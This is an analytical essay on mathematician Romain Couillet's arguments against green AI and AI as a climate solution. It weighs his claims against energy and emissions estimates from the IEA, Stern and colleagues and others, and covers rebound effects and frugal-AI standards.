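# Romain Couillet's case against green AI and AI as a climate solution

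## Who Romain Couillet is and what he argues against

Romain Couillet is a French mathematician and a professor at Université Grenoble Alpes who became known for his work on the theory of machine learning. He argues that AI is not a remedy for the ecological crisis, and that greener AI is no substitute for less AI. These views conflict with official French policy, with much of the research around him in Grenoble, and with his own earlier career, since he helped build the field until 2021 and now wants to shrink it.

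### From random matrices to the decision of 2021

Couillet came to machine learning from telecommunications. Between 2007 and 2010 he worked as an algorithm engineer at ST-Ericsson, a maker of mobile phone chips, while doing a doctorate at the engineering school Supélec. He specialised in random matrix theory, which studies the regular patterns that appear in large tables of random numbers. Big data sets are such tables, so machine learning researchers can use the theory to predict how well some algorithms will perform on them. He and Mérouane Debbah wrote *Random Matrix Methods for Wireless Communications*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2011. In 2013 the CNRS, France's national research organisation, awarded him its bronze medal for early-career researchers. By 2016 he was a full professor at CentraleSupélec, near Paris.

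Couillet then received funding for work on learning algorithms. In 2018 he took up a chair in data science in Grenoble, which was a research programme with its own budget. In June 2019 he added a second chair, "LargeDATA", at MIAI, the city's AI institute. He moved to Grenoble permanently in September 2021 for a professorship on "AI and society", and that October the engineering societies IEEE and SEE gave him the Glavieux award for his work on random matrices in machine learning.

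In the biography on his university page, Couillet writes that he decided in 2021 "to stop working in applied mathematics" and to prepare research and teaching for a "post-industrial era" instead. His subjects now include low-tech (technology that needs few resources and that its users can understand and repair). His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, is milder and describes him as devoted to "redesigning research in applied mathematics and computer science". Redesigning the field presumably means that he thinks it has a future, whereas stopping means he has concluded that it should do without him. His 2021 publications fit the milder wording better, and his 2026 publications fit the harsher one.

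Couillet's career gives him a good deal of authority on how learning algorithms work, on what theory still cannot explain about them, and on how AI research gets its funding, since he held two of the chairs himself. He has rather less authority on carbon accounting and energy economics, where he has no comparable record and where he and his co-authors took their figures from other people's studies.

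### Two claims that are easy to confuse

AI for climate means using AI to cut emissions, adapt to warming or monitor nature. One example is a thermostat that learns when a household is out and turns the heating down. The idea has had official backing in France for years. *L'IA et l'avenir du service public*, a report for the French Senate by Blanc, Havet and Lavarde, quotes the 2018 national AI report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament. Villani's report promised that AI would help to manage energy and other resources, preserve the environment and encourage biodiversity. The Senate's longer report on the subject calls such applications "IA for green". Villani has since written an opinion piece, CDScope's *L'IA aidera les humains à réparer la planète*, whose headline promises that AI will help humans repair the planet, provided they really want to.

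Green AI is work to lower the energy use and emissions of AI systems themselves. An example might be a photo app that recognises faces with a small model on the phone, instead of sending every picture to a data centre as an older version did. Frugal AI is a stricter approach in which the designer sets a budget for energy, data and hardware at the outset and stays within it. Under some definitions, the designer must first ask whether the task needs AI at all.

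Someone can accept either of these ideas without the other. A grid operator could believe that AI saves so much electricity elsewhere that its own consumption hardly matters, and so accept AI for climate but see little need for Green AI. An engineer could doubt that AI will ever reduce emissions but still prefer small models because people will use AI anyway. Many researchers hold both ideas. The climate scientist Le Sommer (2025), in *Enjeux croisés de l'IA et de la science ouverte*, described AI as shaking up the computational geosciences and called for open practices that would make it explainable and frugal. Others who work close to the subject think frugality is not enough, as Kleinpeter (2023) argued in *De l'insuffisance de la frugalité* at a Grenoble conference on frugal learning.

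In 2021 Couillet rejected AI for climate but, with two colleagues, still proposed a light and modest kind of AI similar to frugal AI. Today he rejects both AI for climate and Green AI. The two rejections need different evidence. Against AI for climate, he has to show that an application's environmental benefits compare poorly with all the harm from building and running it. That argument is of little use against Green AI, because a more efficient system does use fewer resources per task. He has to show instead that wider use cancels the saving, or that the saving helps sustain something society would be better off without.

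Couillet calls the attitude behind AI for climate techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social and ecological problems as ones that a new technology will solve. He describes the technology fair Tech&Fest as techno-solutionist in *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l'INRIA*, an undated column about an ideas competition at a research institute. One of the winning projects was OptenHab, a phone app to help people manage energy and heat at home. It would reconstruct the user's dwelling, warn of extreme weather and peaks in consumption, and offer simple tips. Couillet sarcastically congratulates the inventors on the years of study it must have taken to come up with one of these tips, closing the shutters when the sun is on the windows.

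The joke's point is that people already know how to keep a house cool without a phone. That is a fair criticism of that one tip, but Couillet based it on a promotional comic strip and did not look into whether the alerts would save any energy. He also doesn't describe the app as using AI. His columns often criticize green digital technology in general, with AI as the most resource-intensive example.

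### Illich's bicycle

Couillet judges technologies by a standard from the Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich's 1973 book on conviviality. In their 2021 paper *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle devenir un outil convivial?*, Couillet, Amblard and Trystram describe a convivial tool as one that extends people's control over their surroundings without making them dependent on it or increasing inequality. The bicycle is the model case. It lets its rider go further, almost anyone can get one and repair it, and if it breaks down the rider can walk. The car also takes people further, but it fails the test because it spoils other people's living space and narrows what they can do.

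This definition doesn't depend on efficiency, and that matters for everything Couillet later writes about green AI. Just as a car that burns half the fuel is still a car, an AI system that runs on half the electricity may leave its users as dependent as before.

The test is harder to apply than the bicycle example suggests. Couillet and colleagues describe conviviality as a red line that moves with time and place, so a tool may be acceptable while resources are plentiful but not when they run short. They concede that the line is delicate to draw when high-tech methods help to produce a low-tech tool. Two people who fully accept Illich's definition could still disagree about whether a translation program or a weather model meets it.

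Illich's second term, radical monopoly, describes a tool so dominant that it pushes out other ways of meeting the same need. An example is a city laid out for cars, where a person on foot can no longer reach a shop. In 2021 Couillet and his co-authors applied the term to expert knowledge, which a small elite controls and from which the self-taught are shut out, by law in the case of medicine. In *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg* (2022), Couillet, Trystram and Ménissier argued that deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI, had acquired a radical monopoly over whole scientific fields. Ready-made software let any engineer use it as a black box. Funding calls, conferences and job offers then shifted to deep learning, and most of the alternatives lost their place. This claim is about research, but it bears on the climate question because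 a scientist who can only get funding for deep learning will not spend much time finding out whether a method that needs less computing would do.

The 2021 paper cites Alexandre Grothendieck as a precedent for leaving research altogether. Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, decided to abandon scientific research not long after receiving the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. He called research empty, and dangerous in part because of its military uses. Couillet was also a prize-winning mathematician when the paper appeared, but he and his co-authors did not recommend that others leave research, and he kept his professorship.

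### The institutions around him

Grenoble, in the French Alps, is a centre of both microelectronics and computer science, and three of its institutions recur in Couillet's writing.

Inria is the national research institute for digital science and technology, with a branch just outside the city at Montbonnot-Saint-Martin. It organises its researchers into project teams and encourages them to found companies. Couillet calls it a wasteful factory for start-ups. He counts 11 of 74 start-ups founded between 2010 and 2019 as viable and puts the failure rate at 85%. That figure includes 16 companies that do not publish their accounts. If those are not counted as failures, he can point to 47 failures out of 74, or about 64%.

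MIAI, the Multidisciplinary Institute in Artificial Intelligence, funds AI chairs, projects and training at the university, and funded Couillet's own "LargeDATA" chair. In *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle*, a column from late 2025 or soon after, he puts MIAI's public and private funding at about a hundred million euros over five years.

When Couillet attacks "the IMAG", he is criticizing his own workplace. The IMAG building, on the university campus at Saint-Martin-d'Hères, houses the Laboratoire d'informatique de Grenoble (LIG), the computer science laboratory where he has his office.

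These institutions are involved in work on both things Couillet objects to, green AI and AI as a climate solution. Inria and LIG belong to an international coalition for sustainable AI, whose press kit, *Vers une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025), lists them among 11 research centres, alongside 39 companies that include Nvidia, IBM and Mistral AI. Inria also takes part in ARCHES, a joint team with an atmospheric research laboratory. According to UVSQ's *ARCHES, une nouvelle équipe Inria-LATMOS*, the team studies how AI can help predict, reduce and adapt to climate change.

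Sophie Quinton shares his doubts. She leads ADN, a team at Inria Grenoble and LIG whose initials stand for Anthropocene, degrowth and digital technology. In *La science non faite de l'informatique dans l'Anthropocène* (Quinton, 2026), she dates her own change of direction to 2018, three years before his. Couillet has a mixed opinion of such teams. He calls them a local green alibi that is unlikely to change national strategy, but he also reports, citing one of ADN's founders, that Inria's chief executive would like the team to replace the word "degrowth" in its name.

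### Where he publishes

Couillet makes his case in three kinds of writing, which do not carry equal weight. He wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers with other academics, including Denis Trystram, a Grenoble specialist in high-performance computing, and the papers give references for their figures.

Couillet also writes a column in *Le Postillon*, an often satirical Grenoble newspaper that calls him "our mathematician". The column's title plays on a French expression for being too busy to look up, literally "head in the handlebars", by connecting the handlebars to the internet. The column is rude, funny and often unfair, though Couillet does read documents. In the piece on MIAI, he goes through the results of SPRING, an €8.3 million project led by Inria Grenoble to put humanoid robots into care for the elderly, and finds in the project's own assessment that patients preferred dealing with a human.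 That finding is evidence about one robot, not about emissions, and the columns are generally more useful for learning what Couillet thinks than for judging whether he is right.

The last group consists of open texts that he posts on his own page. Some are polemics, while *Captivité et broyage numériques* is closer to a short story. In it, a student interviews Couillet, who speaks for STopMicro, a group that campaigns against the local chip industry. She hates social media but still takes refuge in screens.

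### From 2021 to 2026

Couillet's position hardened over these years as he moved from joint papers to texts of his own, so some of the change in tone may come from writing without co-authors. His co-author Trystram's position did not harden in the same way. Université Grenoble Alpes (2024) advertised a talk Trystram gave that December as offering reflections on "a reasoned use that respects planetary limits".

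In 2021 Couillet and his co-authors asked, in the subtitle of their paper, whether all AI research should stop at once, and answered that it should change course. In 2022 he and two colleagues called for a drastic change in the way AI works. In *Aux IArmes citoyens !*, a column from Donald Trump's second term, he described his own research as "digital dismantling" and dismissed "frugal AI" and "digital greening" as oxymorons. In a later column on MIAI, he called AI a cancer. In *Lisez la thèse !* (20 June 2026), written after the university refused to let one of his doctoral students defend a thesis, he demanded the closure of data centres and semiconductor factories and an end to AI. In another text prompted by the same affair, *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée*, he criticised the scientific method and proposed replacing it with common sense.

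## Can AI repay its ecological cost?

The case for AI as a climate solution depends on whether the environmental gains from AI applications outweigh all the environmental harm of building and running them. In their 2021 paper, Couillet and colleagues called the net balance strongly negative. They based this on the growth of digital emissions, the commercial origins of AI and the dependence that smart systems create.

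### The argument of 2021

The carbon footprint of digital technology was growing by 6 to 9% a year, according to figures the three authors took from the Shift Project, a French think tank. Total emissions would have to fall by 5 to 7% a year to meet the Paris agreement's goal of keeping warming below 2°C. They added that AI's footprint was growing faster than the digital sector's as a whole.

Over ten years, growth of 6% a year would multiply digital emissions by 1.8, and growth of 9% would multiply them by 2.4. Annual cuts of 5% would reduce total emissions to 0.6 of their starting level over the same period, and cuts of 7% would reduce them to about 0.5. Digital technology's share of all emissions would therefore grow roughly three to five times. In France, where Blanc and colleagues put that share at 2.5% of CO2 emissions, it would reach about 7 to 12%.

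The calculation assumes that both trends hold for a decade, but the annual cut is a target that the world has not been meeting. If total emissions stayed flat instead, the digital share would roughly double. These figures cover only the emissions that digital technology produces. A growing industry can still be good for the climate if it cuts more emissions elsewhere than it adds, as a heat pump factory might.

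Couillet and colleagues doubted that AI would make up for its ecological damage because of what people built it for. They admitted that few studies break down how AI is used, but from those they could compare, they identified the biggest uses as filtering emails and social media posts, recommending advertisements, other commercial services, and video surveillance. They saw environmental uses, such as counting species, mostly as by-products of investment in industrial productivity, much as medical robotics has benefited from military and commercial research.

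That is a fair description of who pays for AI, but how it affects the net balance depends on which environmental impacts one counts. Suppose a biologist trains a small model to recognise birdsong, on chips that exist because advertising companies wanted them. The companies would have bought the chips anyway, so the model adds only the electricity it uses, and giving it up would save almost nothing. Couillet and his co-authors instead weigh AI's environmental uses against the environmental impact of the whole industry. That is the right test of the claim that AI as a whole helps the climate, but a poor way to decide whether the biologist should go ahead.

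They then turned to a promise popular at the time, that 5G networks would connect vast numbers of sensors to AI, which would reduce consumption in homes, cities and farms. They wrote that no study reported a net gain after counting the environmental impact of making, installing and powering the devices. It seems reasonable to ask the people selling such systems for proof. Still, the lack of such a study is not evidence of a net loss, and the authors did not describe how they had searched for one.

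Their remaining objection is about resilience, and it would apply even if connected systems were proven to cut emissions. Such systems make people depend on high-tech equipment just when, in the authors' view, society must prepare to live on much less energy. A town whose heating relies on networked sensors will need spare parts, software updates and a working network to keep its homes warm.

The argument's weak point is that nearly all its numbers are costs. The words "strongly negative" close a paragraph about the energy needed to train neural networks, but the authors never estimate what AI's environmental uses save. Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the costs were rising quickly and nobody had shown gains to match.

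In *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l'INRIA*, Couillet mocked the advice about shutters given by an app called OptenHab. In the comic strip that promotes the app, three friends complain about the heat, and one says that no tool exists for keeping a home cool. Couillet adds that he must mean no digital tool. The app may not use AI, but it shows how hard it is to count a gain. Only shutters that would otherwise have stayed open count towards its savings. If most users already close theirs, the app saves next to nothing, however good its advice. Larger estimates of what AI could save also depend on a guess about what people would have done without it.

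### The paper's figures, then and now

The 2021 paper makes an error about training that understates its own case. It says the computing power used to train the largest models doubles every 3.4 months, and equates this with growth of 200% a year, which would be a tripling. Doubling every 3.4 months is about an 11.5-fold increase a year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the source of the figure, also gives roughly a factor of ten a year. Growth has slowed since then but is still very fast. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, puts it at fivefold a year for leading language models, a doubling every 5.2 months.

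The authors also thought that AI was close to saturation. They wrote that halving a model's error rate meant multiplying the computing used in training by 2 to the 9th power, or about 500. They cited *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), which expected the demand for computing to constrain deep learning soon and to push researchers towards more efficient methods. But a 500-fold increase is only nine doublings, which would have taken about two and a half years at the pace the authors cited and would take just under four at today's. Developers could continue for quite a while, provided that someone paid for the chips and the electricity.

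Couillet and his co-authors also described AI as limited to narrow tasks such as vision, games and some handling of language. That is no longer true. In October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. It is now hard to argue that AI's benefits will stay small because AI is about to stall. Whether those benefits will outweigh its ecological cost remains open, because proving theorems does not in itself reduce emissions, and a more capable system attracts more users and needs more data centres.

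The paper gives the footprint of one large model as 1.3 million kWh of electricity and 500 tonnes of CO2. These are rounded figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimated 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes for its training. The paper equates the 500 tonnes with the life cycle of three SUVs, which looks wrong. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) put an average car's lifetime emissions, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, or 57 tonnes, so each SUV would have to emit about three times as much as an average car. The number three may come from Patterson and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3's training to about three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York.

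The three authors avoided a more famous mistake. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that an automated search through many possible model designs emitted about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, where the search had taken place, found that this estimate was 88 times too high because the search had used small test tasks and efficient machines. Press reports also mistook the figure for the emissions from training one model. Blanc and colleagues repeated this error in their 2025 Senate report, which says that a single model with 200 million parameters emits more than five cars. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that training a model of that size once emitted 192 pounds, or about 87 kilograms.

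Even the better figure is a poor guide to AI's total footprint. It is based on average American electricity and leaves out the manufacture of the hardware. Patterson and colleagues found that the choice of model, processor and data centre could change emissions by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They also cited an estimate by the chip maker Nvidia that 80 to 90% of machine learning work is running finished models, not training them. The 2021 paper makes a comparison with the human brain, which uses a fifth of the 2 to 5 kWh that a person eats each day. That comparison has a similar flaw. Training GPT-3 used enough electricity to power a brain for roughly 45 to 110 lifetimes, but the finished model can serve any number of people.

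Today's models take far more resources to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 GWh of electricity, about 240 times as much as GPT-3. It also estimates emissions of 150,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and water use of 750 million litres. Companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run, according to Epoch AI. A life-cycle analysis by the French company Mistral, which the programmer Willison quotes on a blog, put the emissions of its model Large 2 at 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent after 18 months of use. The Grok 4 and Large 2 totals cover different things, so they are not a fair comparison of the two companies.

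The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has the best figures for the sector as a whole. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Their consumption rose by 17% that year, and consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

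The 2021 claim that has held up best is therefore that AI's footprint is growing faster than the rest of the digital sector's, though from a small base. *AI and climate change*, part of the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, put data centres' emissions at around 180 million tonnes of CO2, or 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. Defenders of AI as a climate solution do not need to show enormous savings to offset these emissions.

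### What AI might save

In the same 2025 report, the IEA estimated what existing AI applications could save by 2035 if widely used. A better fuel mix, for instance, can improve the energy efficiency of cement production by more than 2%. Better routes and driving can make transport 5 to 10% more efficient, and smarter control of heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10%. In total, the agency estimated that widespread use could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, three to four times what it expects all data centres to emit that year. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring.

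This is a projection, and the agency says there is "currently no momentum" to ensure the adoption it assumes. It warns that the effect could be marginal without better access to data, more digital skills and suitable rules. It mentions the rebound effect, the extra use that follows an efficiency gain, and people who might leave public transport for self-driving cars, but subtracts nothing for them. It also lists the detection of methane leaks among AI's benefits but deducts nothing for any additional oil and gas that AI helps companies extract. Axios (2025), in *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*, quotes the agency's overall judgement that the possible reductions are far larger than data centres' emissions but "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

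The IEA's 2026 update estimates that well-documented AI uses could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, around 3% of the world's final consumption. It also estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, global energy demand could rise by 1 to 4%. The agency does not subtract one figure from the other, and it considers energy policy more important than AI-driven growth. But the two effects are about the same size, so growth could use up all the energy that AI saves.

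The energy industry is also taking up AI tools more slowly than technology companies are building data centres, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. This supports the old by-product argument, although chatbots and agents, as well as advertising, now drive investment. In the agency's survey of energy companies, the biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. More capable AI might help with that, but it can do less about missing data. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

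*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more optimistic estimate. Nicholas Stern is a climate economist at the London School of Economics, and several of his co-authors work for Systemiq, a consultancy. They studied electricity, meat and dairy, and cars, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. For each low-carbon product, they judged how affordable, attractive and accessible it would be in 2035 with and without AI. They then converted these ratings into market shares based on how earlier technologies spread.

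"Green and intelligent: the role of AI in the climate transition" estimates that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, while data centres and AI of every kind would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. The largest part of the high estimate, 3 billion tonnes, comes from AI making alternatives to meat and dairy tastier and cheaper, which raises their market share to 27 to 50%, compared with 8 to 14% without AI. Even without this speculative saving, electricity and cars would save about 2.3 billion tonnes, more than the highest estimate of the added emissions. But 1.8 billion of that depends on AI raising the output of solar and wind power by up to 20% through better forecasting and grid management. Without this saving too, only 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes remain, and AI's own emissions could well exceed them.

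These savings are also projections. Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects and any influence of AI on emission-intensive activities, which would include oil and gas production. They suggest that positive rebounds could increase the savings, for example if the saved energy were used to capture carbon. But negative rebounds would reduce the savings, so leaving rebounds out does not make the estimate cautious. Outsiders cannot easily check the calculation because Systemiq holds the data and shares them only on request.

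The French Senate report by Blanc and colleagues is more modest. It presents ten examples, including acoustic detection of leaks in water pipes and prediction of heatwaves up to a month ahead, and describes the uses as still very exploratory. The senators neither measure nor project the total emissions avoided, and they leave open whether AI's environmental services make up for its footprint. They illustrate rebound with AI that eases traffic, which leads people to move further from work and burn more fuel, but they don't quantify the effect. The clearest saving they report is in money and time. The head of the national mapping institute told them that AI had made land-use maps three times faster and three times cheaper to produce. None of the ten examples involves oil and gas, but elsewhere the senators list finding mineral deposits for deep-sea mining among the things AI does well. Few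 ecologists would consider that a benefit.

In 2021 Couillet and his co-authors wrote that no study reported a net gain from connecting sensors to AI. Two large studies have since found that AI in general could bring one, but neither measured it. The industry's own claims rest on weaker evidence. Microsoft and PwC estimated that AI could cut global emissions by 1.5 to 4% by 2030, and Google and BCG estimated 5 to 10%. Stern and colleagues, who favour AI for climate, criticised both estimates because companies selling AI had produced them without peer review or full disclosure of their methods.

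The energy analyst Ketan Joshi reviewed 154 statements about AI's climate benefits by companies and institutions, including the IEA. Joshi (2026), in *NEW REPORT – The AI climate hoax*, found that the evidence tended to be weak whoever made the claim. Only 26% of the statements cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence, according to *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* by CAAD, a coalition against climate disinformation. CAAD called 74% of the claims "unproven", which matches the share without an academic citation. Some of these claims cite other kinds of evidence, and a claim without a citation can still be true. The review is independent of the technology industry, but CAAD and other campaign groups supported it.

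Joshi also found that most of the claimed benefits came from older and smaller systems, such as those that forecast wind, while most of the new harm probably comes from generative AI for consumers. Friends of the Earth, which also backed the review, reports that it found no case of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot bringing about a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. If that is right, a single net balance for all AI is misleading, because a government could pay for better wind forecasts and still refuse permission for a new data centre. That would be closer to the light, modest AI that Couillet and his co-authors proposed in 2021 than to his later demand to end AI altogether.

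## Why he rejects making AI frugal

In 2021 Couillet still thought AI researchers could reform their field. He, Amblard and Trystram wanted researchers to stop putting performance above all else and to ask what machine learning could do for people with a limited energy supply. He has since called frugal AI a contradiction in terms, although he and his co-authors' favorite example was both frugal and a product of AI.

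### The convivial AI of 2021

Couillet and colleagues found it hard to justify further research on deep neural networks, or on the power-hungry hardware that trains them. They would keep existing networks that could run on light equipment. New work would rely on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, and on methods derived from linear regression, which predicts a result from a weighted sum of measurements. These methods need little data, run on an ordinary laptop and rest on well-understood theory. Their final, more unusual aim was for researchers to use computers to find patterns that people could then learn and apply themselves, until they no longer needed the computer.

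The main example came from Tanzania, where a team led by a Dr d'Acremont wanted to improve the diagnosis of sick children in places without health professionals or electricity. The team collected data locally, ran a range of learning algorithms on them, compared the results closely and kept the algorithm that was easiest to explain. From this it produced a handwritten decision tree that local carers could follow without any device. Neural networks performed no better and were too hard to explain to be acceptable.

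Couillet's undated slides in *AI faces planetary limits* describe an intermediate stage, when the tree was on a tablet. According to the slides, mortality was already low, but the tablet was useless without power and contained rare metals that other children had mined. The paper tree removed both problems. Neither the slides nor the 2021 paper gives mortality figures, so it's unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost when the team switched from the tablet to paper.

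The example is a good argument for simple methods where a diagnosis depends on a few signs that a carer can check. It is less helpful for a task like translation, which nobody can reduce to a sheet of questions. The village also still depends on a computer elsewhere, because someone will have to rerun the algorithms if the local diseases change.

In their 2022 article *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg*, Couillet, Trystram and Ménissier explained why such methods struggle to gain attention. The theory of deep learning dates from the 1980s, but the technique had spread to nearly every branch of engineering and to the life sciences in about ten years. They argued that its radical monopoly changes the norms by which researchers produce and share knowledge. Their argument is debatable for image recognition and language, where deep learning replaced older tools largely because it worked better,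 but it is stronger where people choose deep learning out of habit.

Bouveret (2023), in *Enseigner l'IA frugale?*, described such a habit among engineering students in Grenoble. Bouveret works in the same laboratory as Couillet and was speaking at a conference on frugal learning. When the students could choose their own AI project, all of them used machine learning and about 80 to 90% used deep learning. None of the projects dealt with the environment, or with science more generally. The Tanzanian team had to try the alternatives to learn that a neural network had no advantage.

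### From reform to rejection

Couillet's reasons for turning against greener AI are scattered over several kinds of text, and some of them concern digital technology as a whole.

The earliest argument appears in the 2021 paper. Its three authors warned that the blurred line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of high-tech methods served as an alibi for green growth, the idea that an economy can keep expanding while doing less ecological damage. For example, a technology company could point to a decision tree on paper in Tanzania while it built another data centre. The warning applies to high technology in general. It is a stronger objection to the company's conduct than to the decision tree, and the authors still recommended such tools in 2021.

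In his slides on AI, Couillet goes further and calls "more efficiency" a "fateful illusion", but he gives no calculation to support this.

His objection to carbon accounting dates from 2026 and applies to science and all digital technology. In *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée*, he writes that reporting the grams of CO2 emitted by an email will not change a researcher's course. He borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's idea that people cannot comprehend what they are doing because its scale is too great, and concludes that information has to stir the emotions before anyone acts on it.

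Bouveret's students offer some support for this. They built their systems first, then measured energy use at the end because their teachers required it. In another project, explicitly about environmental and social issues, some students took efficiency seriously but never questioned assumptions such as the need for more data centres.

The evidence from professionals is more mixed. For *Statactivism Up and Down the Stack*, Lenoir and Parker (2025) interviewed nine specialists who assess AI's environmental footprint. The specialists also questioned whether measurement leads to radical enough change. But because of the tension between making AI efficient and asking whether anyone needs it, some organised with other workers against management, and others left their employers. So people who work with these numbers do sometimes change course, even if readers of an email's carbon footprint do not.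 Couillet opened the 2021 paper with carbon figures himself.

Couillet's funding argument, in the column *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle*, is mainly about AI. He describes a doctoral student, E., who wanted to work in health but found that only projects mentioning AI could get money. E. ended up designing an AI-based educational game for health workers and told him, "I work with AI but I hate it!" Another student, T., wanted to do research for the planet. A professor had promised to find a grant for an ecological subject, but it fell through, and T. went to work on stealth materials for combat drones with money from the French defence innovation agency.

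These are two anecdotes, and neither involves green AI, but the same thing could easily happen there. A student who cares about the climate may find that the available grant is for making neural networks more efficient, and so join a field they would rather see shrink. Trystram's chair at MIAI, which has existed since 2019, is closely concerned with frugal AI, so the institute does not fund only large systems. But researchers still have to work on AI to benefit from its funding.

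Couillet's complaint about green cover, in the earlier column *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l'INRIA*, concerns digital technology in general. He counts two critical teams, ADN and STEEP, among the 23 at Inria's Grenoble centre, so his low expectations of them are understandable. But a team whose name reportedly displeases Inria's chief executive is not very convenient cover. Quinton of ADN has also helped set up workshops on the impacts of research and a working group on the environmental politics of digital technology. Couillet does not examine whether these have changed anything in the other 21 teams, which would be a better test of his charge.

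### When more efficient AI uses more energy

Even if all these complaints are fair, a more efficient system might still reduce energy use. The rebound effect is the mechanism that could prove Couillet right, and it starts from simple arithmetic:

total energy = energy per use × number of uses

If a chatbot uses 90% less energy per answer, its total energy consumption falls only if people ask for fewer than ten times as many answers. If they ask for twenty times as many, total consumption doubles.

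Bouveret made a version of this calculation in 2023. If a breakthrough cut the energy of each computing operation to a tenth, but the computing used to train models kept growing at its past rate, energy use would return to its old level within two years at best. At the more recent rate of fivefold growth a year for leading language models, it would take about 17 months. Bouveret concluded that efficiency pushes limits back without reducing the impact in the medium term, and that teachers should stop presenting frugality as a reduction in environmental harm. Couillet does not make this calculation in the 2021 paper, or in the slides and columns in which he attacks green technology.

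That calculation assumes computing would have grown anyway, so it does not depend on a rebound effect. The breakthrough would then be worth having, because consumption would be ten times higher without it. Efficiency gains are self-defeating only if they cause the extra use. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines made coal more attractive and Britain burned more of it. At the same Grenoble conference, Kleinpeter applied Jevons' paradox to frugal AI, arguing that if a technology takes fewer resources to produce, companies in a free market will produce more of it.

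How much an efficiency gain increases use depends on demand. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: an efficiency gain, and demand that responds to it. Economists measure that response as an elasticity. If energy per use and price both fall by 90%, an elasticity of 1 means ten times as much use and no change in total energy. With an elasticity of 0.5, use roughly triples and total energy falls by about two-thirds. But electricity is only part of the price of an AI service. If it made up a fifth of the cost, a 90% saving on electricity would reduce the cost by 18%, which is unlikely to multiply use by ten. Better algorithms can have a larger effect because they also save on chips.

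Growth in AI use has outweighed some very large efficiency gains. On the International Energy Agency's figures, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, despite a fall of at least tenfold in the energy used per task. If the tasks had stayed the same, the centres would have had to do at least 15 times as many to use that much electricity, but much of the increase probably came from heavier tasks and from training new models.

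Google's experience is similar. One generation of its AI chips, the TPU v4, was 2.7 times as energy-efficient as the one before. But the company said that further use of AI could make it harder to reduce emissions, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which measures the energy use, water use and carbon emissions from running language models, also describes total use as growing far faster than efficiency per task.

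These figures don't show how much of the growth came from efficiency, because investment, competition and more capable models would also have increased use. Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford examined the causes in a 2025 paper on Jevons' paradox. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, draws on their work to distinguish two kinds of rebound. Direct rebound is when people use a system more because it has become more efficient, while indirect rebound is when they spend the time or money AI saves them on something else that consumes resources. Like Luccioni and her colleagues, the review blames the industry's commercial incentives, and it calls for regulation that would turn efficiency gains into real reductions.

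This remedy is a problem for Couillet's position. If a government limited the electricity that data centres could use, more efficient models would do more within that limit. Rebound is therefore a good reason to combine efficiency with a limit rather than give up on efficiency. Couillet could still object, on Illich's grounds, that people would remain dependent on AI. Kleinpeter made the related point that a frugal AI can serve thoroughly anti-ecological ends, and asked whether anyone should want to go on clearing the Amazon with solar-powered bulldozers.

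Researchers who care about ecological limits often discuss efficiency without discussing rebound. At LIMITS, a workshop series on computing within such limits, around 60% of papers mention efficiency but only about 20% also discuss rebound or Jevons' paradox, according to *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026).

### What the defenders of frugal AI reply

No frugal AI researcher seems to have named Couillet and answered his arguments. Defenders of frugal AI respond to the same arguments without mentioning him.

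Their best answer is a reference document that AFNOR, the French standards body, published in June 2024. *Quelle est la place de l'IA frugale ?* (Nicod, 2026) notes that it came with 31 practical guidance sheets. According to the *Frugal AI Guide*, which summarises the approach for data scientists, designers of a frugal service must demonstrate that they need AI at all, adopt good practices, and try to stay within planetary limits. The guide recommends simple methods such as decision trees wherever possible, and warns that efficiency gains can increase the overall impact. AFNOR also distinguishes efficiency from sobriety, which it defines as the ability to settle for a sufficient result (quoted in Gangloff, 2026, *Impacts environnementaux du numérique*). For example, a company whose simple spam filter works well enough would keep it, even if a large language model caught a few more messages.

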